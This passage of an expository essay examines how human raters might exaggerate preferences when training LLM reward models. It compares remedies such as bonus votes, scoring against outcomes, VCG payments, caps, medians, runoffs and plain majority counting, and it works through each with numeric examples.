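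Bonus votes can also hurt people who care about several proposals, because they lose influence over the ones on which they don't use the bonus. Casella and Gelman find that a bonus vote of the right size always raises expected welfare above that of simple majority voting, but one that is too large can lower it. If the population is evenly split and the stronger preferences lie mostly on one side, bonus votes of any size beat majority voting, and the advantage persists in large populations.

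Bonus votes show which of a rater's preferences are strongest, but not how strong they are compared with other people's, because a rater who hardly cares about any of the pairs gets as many votes as one who cares a great deal. Raters would also need to see a batch of comparisons before using their votes, and if the reward model shares features across pairs, they could concentrate those votes on one cause.

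### Scoring answers against outcomes

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes scoring raters as weather forecasters can be scored, by comparing the probabilities they give with what happens. Each rater reports a number x between 0 and 1, the probability that A is the better response. The system averages the reports using a weight for each rater, trains and deploys the model, and learns from customers' experience which response was better. It then multiplies each rater's weight by 1 minus a small constant times that rater's average squared error.

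Suppose a rater believes that A will prove better with probability p. Their squared error is (1 − x)² if it does and x² if it does not, so they expect an error of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when x = p. With p = 0.7, an honest report gives an expected error of 0.21 and a report of 1 gives 0.30. A rater who wants the most weight should therefore report 0.7.

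The result depends on letting raters report a number. If they could only choose A or B, the scoring rule would reward exaggeration, because always choosing A would give an expected error of 0.30, while honestly choosing A seven times in ten would give 0.42.

Hao and Duan also assume that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater who cares about what the policy writes might accept a smaller weight later in exchange for a larger effect now. Their formula sets the constant to about 0.12 for five raters and 100 rounds. Suppose every pair has p = 0.7, our rater starts with a tenth of the weight, and the others' reports average 0.5 while their weights shrink as fast as an honest rater's. If our rater always reports 0.7, the pooled rate stays at 0.52. If they always report 1, their weight falls to about a third of what it would have been with honest reports, and the pooled rate falls from 0.55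 in the first round to 0.518 in the last. It still averages 0.531 over all rounds. The penalty removes roughly two thirds of the gain from exaggerating, and the best plan is probably to report honestly early on and exaggerate near the end, when there is little future weight to lose.

The outcome is the hardest requirement to meet. For a factual question, it could be whether an answer turned out to be correct, but for a matter of taste it can only be what some other people prefer. The model treats a rater's own preference and their forecast of the outcome as the same number. If they differ, the rule rewards the forecast, so a rater who likes formal answers but expects customers to dislike them does better by reporting the customers' taste. Hao and Duan tested the method in simulations with randomly generated preferences and outcomes, with no real raters who could respond to the incentive.

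### Payments

Another way to discourage false claims is to charge raters for the effect their reports have on others. The best-known scheme of this kind is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Suppose the policy will write either A or B, and the other raters together value B 50 cents more than A. A rater whose report tips the decision to A pays 50 cents. A rater who values A 85 cents more than B comes out 35 cents ahead, and claiming $4.60 instead would change neither the decision nor the payment. A rater who values A only 20 cents more could also tip the decision by exaggerating, but would lose 30 cents.

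Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine these payments with Bradley–Terry fits. In their application, an electricity grid operator pays households to shift their consumption. Each household chooses between pairs of options, and the operator fits the household's costs from these choices and calculates payments from the fitted costs. Landolt and colleagues prove that no household can gain more than a small amount by misreporting, even if it changes its strategy from question to question. This amount shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of questions.

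For reward training, the payments are a stronger remedy than a cap, but they are hard to use. The theorem requires each person to answer more than f(f + 1)/2 questions, where f is the number of features. That means more than 55 questions for ten features and more than half a million for 1,000. The developers would also have to express everyone's preferences in money, which gives richer raters more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues, like Hao and Duan, regard payments as hard to implement.

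The fits also assume that every household's choices are equally noisy. If they aren't, a household that chooses very consistently will appear to have larger costs than it does. Landolt and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model can include a separate noise parameter for each person, but they assume that the operator already knows its value.

### A slope for each rater

Suppose developers estimate that parameter from the data. They replace the usual choice probability with

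σ(α(r(A) − r(B))),

where the slope α differs between raters but the rewards are shared. A rater who triples every utility gap then gets a slope three times as large, and the shared rewards need not change. The method requires rater labels and many pairs, because on a single pair only the product of α and the reward gap affects the answers. It also can't distinguish a rater who exaggerates from one who is unusually steady.

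However, a larger slope also gives a rater's labels more weight. Suppose two raters supply equally many labels for a pair. One honestly prefers B and chooses it 70% of the time. The other prefers A equally strongly but answers as if the reward gap were three times as large, and so chooses A 93% of the time. Honest answers from both would give a fitted gap of zero. The standard fit gives 0.46 in favor of A. If the developers have already learned from other pairs that the slopes are 1 and 3, and use them in the fit, the gap is 0.50. Each label from the second rater then has three times the weight, because a larger slope in the model represents a more reliable judge.

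Dividing each label's loss by the rater's slope would reduce the gap only to 0.23. The problem is worse when a rater always chooses the favored response. As long as the fitted rewards rank every pair as the rater does, raising the slope lowers the loss, so the slope grows without limit. Any later disagreement between the rewards and that rater's choices then adds a very large loss.

### Caps

Developers can limit any one rater's influence, for example by treating a choice rate above 0.9 as 0.9. In the running example, constant choice would then give a gap of 0.16 instead of 0.20. The rater still gains by exaggerating, since honest answers would give 0.08. A rater with p = 0.55 gains more, going from 0.02 to 0.16. The cap also reduces the influence of an honest rater with a choice rate of 0.99, perhaps because B contains dangerous advice, from 0.197 to 0.16.

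Other limits have similar effects. Landolt and colleagues restrict the size of each household's fitted weights, which keeps the estimates finite even if every answer goes the same way. Limiting each rater's share s of the labels reduces the gain s(1 − p) proportionally, so halving the share halves the gain but requires twice as many raters. However, a group that exaggerates together gains as much as one rater with the group's total share.

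### Taking the median

An average moves whenever one person reports a more extreme number, but a median usually doesn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit separate reward weights to each rater, then take the median for each feature. Suppose the two responses differ in one feature, so each rater's estimate is a single gap. Four raters have gaps of −1, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and our rater has 0.85. The median is 0.2 and the average is 0.03. If our rater answers as though the gap were 4.6, the average rises to 0.78, but the median stays at 0.2 because the rater was already above it. They could move the median only by reporting a value below it, which would shift the result toward B, the response they like less.

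A rater at or below the median can raise it by exaggerating. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.6, 0.85, 1.2 and 2.0, our rater, at 0.85, can lift the median to 1.2 by reporting anything above 1.2. This has no effect in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, because their policy has no KL penalty. The policy uses as much of a feature as it can if the median weight on that feature is positive, and as little as it can if the median is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, and a rater who wants A can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating a preference that was already positive.

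With a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap matters again. At β = 1 with an even reference policy, raising the median from 0.85 to 1.2 increases the policy's share of A from 70% to 77%, and the rater gains about 0.06. One rater can raise the median only as far as the next rater's value. But if every rater who prefers A exaggerates, that limit rises too, and the median can reach the method's own cap. The median therefore removes the incentive in the setting for which Kleine Buening and colleagues designed it, but only limits it in the standard setting.

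In practice, the method must estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. It builds a range of plausible weights for each rater, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable plausible median, which the researchers call a pessimistic median. Estimation errors can flip the sign of the median, so a rater may still gain a little by misreporting. The gain is at most proportional to √(f/n), where f is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater, multiplied by a factor that is larger if the rater's comparisons give little information about some of the policies that training could produce.

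The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the policy must be able to combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. Otherwise, a rater might accept a loss on one feature to gain on another. The bound also includes a constant that grows with the largest possible reward gap, z, as 2 + e^z + e^(−z). This is the slope of the logit, which is about 5 at a gap of 1 and 150 at a gap of 5. If the 227 annotators in MultiPref shared the work equally, each would supply about n = 184 labels. With f = 1,000 features, √(f/n) would already be 2.3, so the guarantee would rule out very little.

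Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how much average utility the method loses when raters are honest. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of raters k grows, and the other is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of questions each rater answers. Doubling the number of raters therefore requires four times as many questions per rater to keep the second part from growing. The first part shrinks because, according to their proof, the median of many raters' preferences comes close to the average. That is true if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. In the 60/40 example, the median gap is 0.20 in favor of A and the average gap is 1.06 in favor of B, and adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't bring the two closer.

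Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion, that a median makes raters dishonest. They assume raters want their reports to receive weight, and a median gives weight only to the report it selects. If everyone else reports 0.4, a rater who believes 0.7 can be selected only by also reporting 0.4. Everyone reporting the same number is therefore an equilibrium, even if no one believes that number. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume raters care only about what the policy does, not whose number is selected. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether raters want to influence the model or be recognized by the system.

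### What strategyproofness costs

A method is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without extra assumptions like those behind the median, any strategyproof method with k raters can lose at least (k − 1)/k of the best achievable average utility. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result that if three or more candidates can win an election, the only strategyproof voting rule is one where the same voter's favorite always wins.

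Letting one rater decide can greatly lower average utility. Suppose ten raters judge responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine value response B at 1 and response A at almost 0, while the tenth values A at 1 and B at just under 1. If the tenth rater decides, the policy writes A and the average utility is about 0.1. Writing B would have given nearly 1.

Choosing the deciding rater by lottery does not solve the problem, because it can pass over a response that everyone likes. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favorite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, and all ten value the same second choice at just under 1. The lottery always picks somebody's favorite, so the average utility is about 0.1, while the shared second choice would give almost 1. The other possibility, restricting the outcome to two fixed responses, fails if nobody likes either.

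These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The theorem also does not show how easily raters could find a profitable misreport. Its main lesson for developers is that they must either accept some manipulation or restrict the problem.

### Scores followed by a runoff

Some versions of score voting leave a little room for manipulation in the first round and remove the reward for it in the second. Voters score every candidate, and the two with the highest averages go to a runoff counted from the same ballots. Each ballot then counts as one full vote for whichever finalist it scored higher, however small the margin.

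The runoff changes how the voter who values A, B and C at 2, 1.9 and 0 should score them. Without it, the best ballot might give both A and B the full 10 points. But a voter who scores them equally has no say if they meet in the runoff, so giving them 10 and 9 is better. The voter can still exaggerate, for example by giving B only 1 point to keep it out of the runoff. Voters who are sure that their favorite will qualify can also give points to a weak rival in the hope that their favorite will face it.

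Developers could do something similar when they have a short list of responses to a prompt. In the earlier example, where 60 raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first when everyone exaggerates. A runoff between A and B, the two responses with the highest average win rates, gives A the win by 60 to 40. But a runoff only picks a winner and doesn't give a reward for every response the policy might write. Developers would need to turn the results into new training labels, and those labels would again record only which response won.

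With two responses, both always reach the final, and the scores have no effect. The runoff is then a simple majority vote.

### Counting plain votes

The simplest remedy is to ask each rater once which response is better, count each answer as one vote, and read a win rate of 0.7 as "70% of raters prefer A", not as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. With two responses, the rater's best strategy is still to choose the favored one, and that is now also the honest answer. Casella and Gelman likewise count it as an advantage of majority voting on yes-or-no proposals that voters can't gain by lying.

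The training procedure would hardly need to change, since the Bradley–Terry fit already works from win rates. The main change would be to tell raters to give their settled view, not their momentary impression. This would also give raters equal influence. At present, someone who takes "which is better?" literally has more influence than someone who wavers, even if both have the same preference. Raters who still waver would have less influence. One with p = 0.7 picks B three times in ten, and taking the majority of three separate answers would raise their rate for A only to 78%, at three times the cost.

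In exchange, developers lose information about how strongly raters prefer a response. The 60 raters with a gap of 0.20 outvote the 40 with a gap of 2.94, and the assistant for college applicants stops mentioning the Pell Grant. Developers who know that a minority has much more at stake would have to protect it in some other way, such as a separate rule for that topic or a few bonus votes.

With three or more responses, plain votes are not strategyproof. As in a Borda election, a rater who favors A can gain by choosing C over B to lower B's score, even if they prefer B to C. The Borda experiments suggest that few raters would do so.
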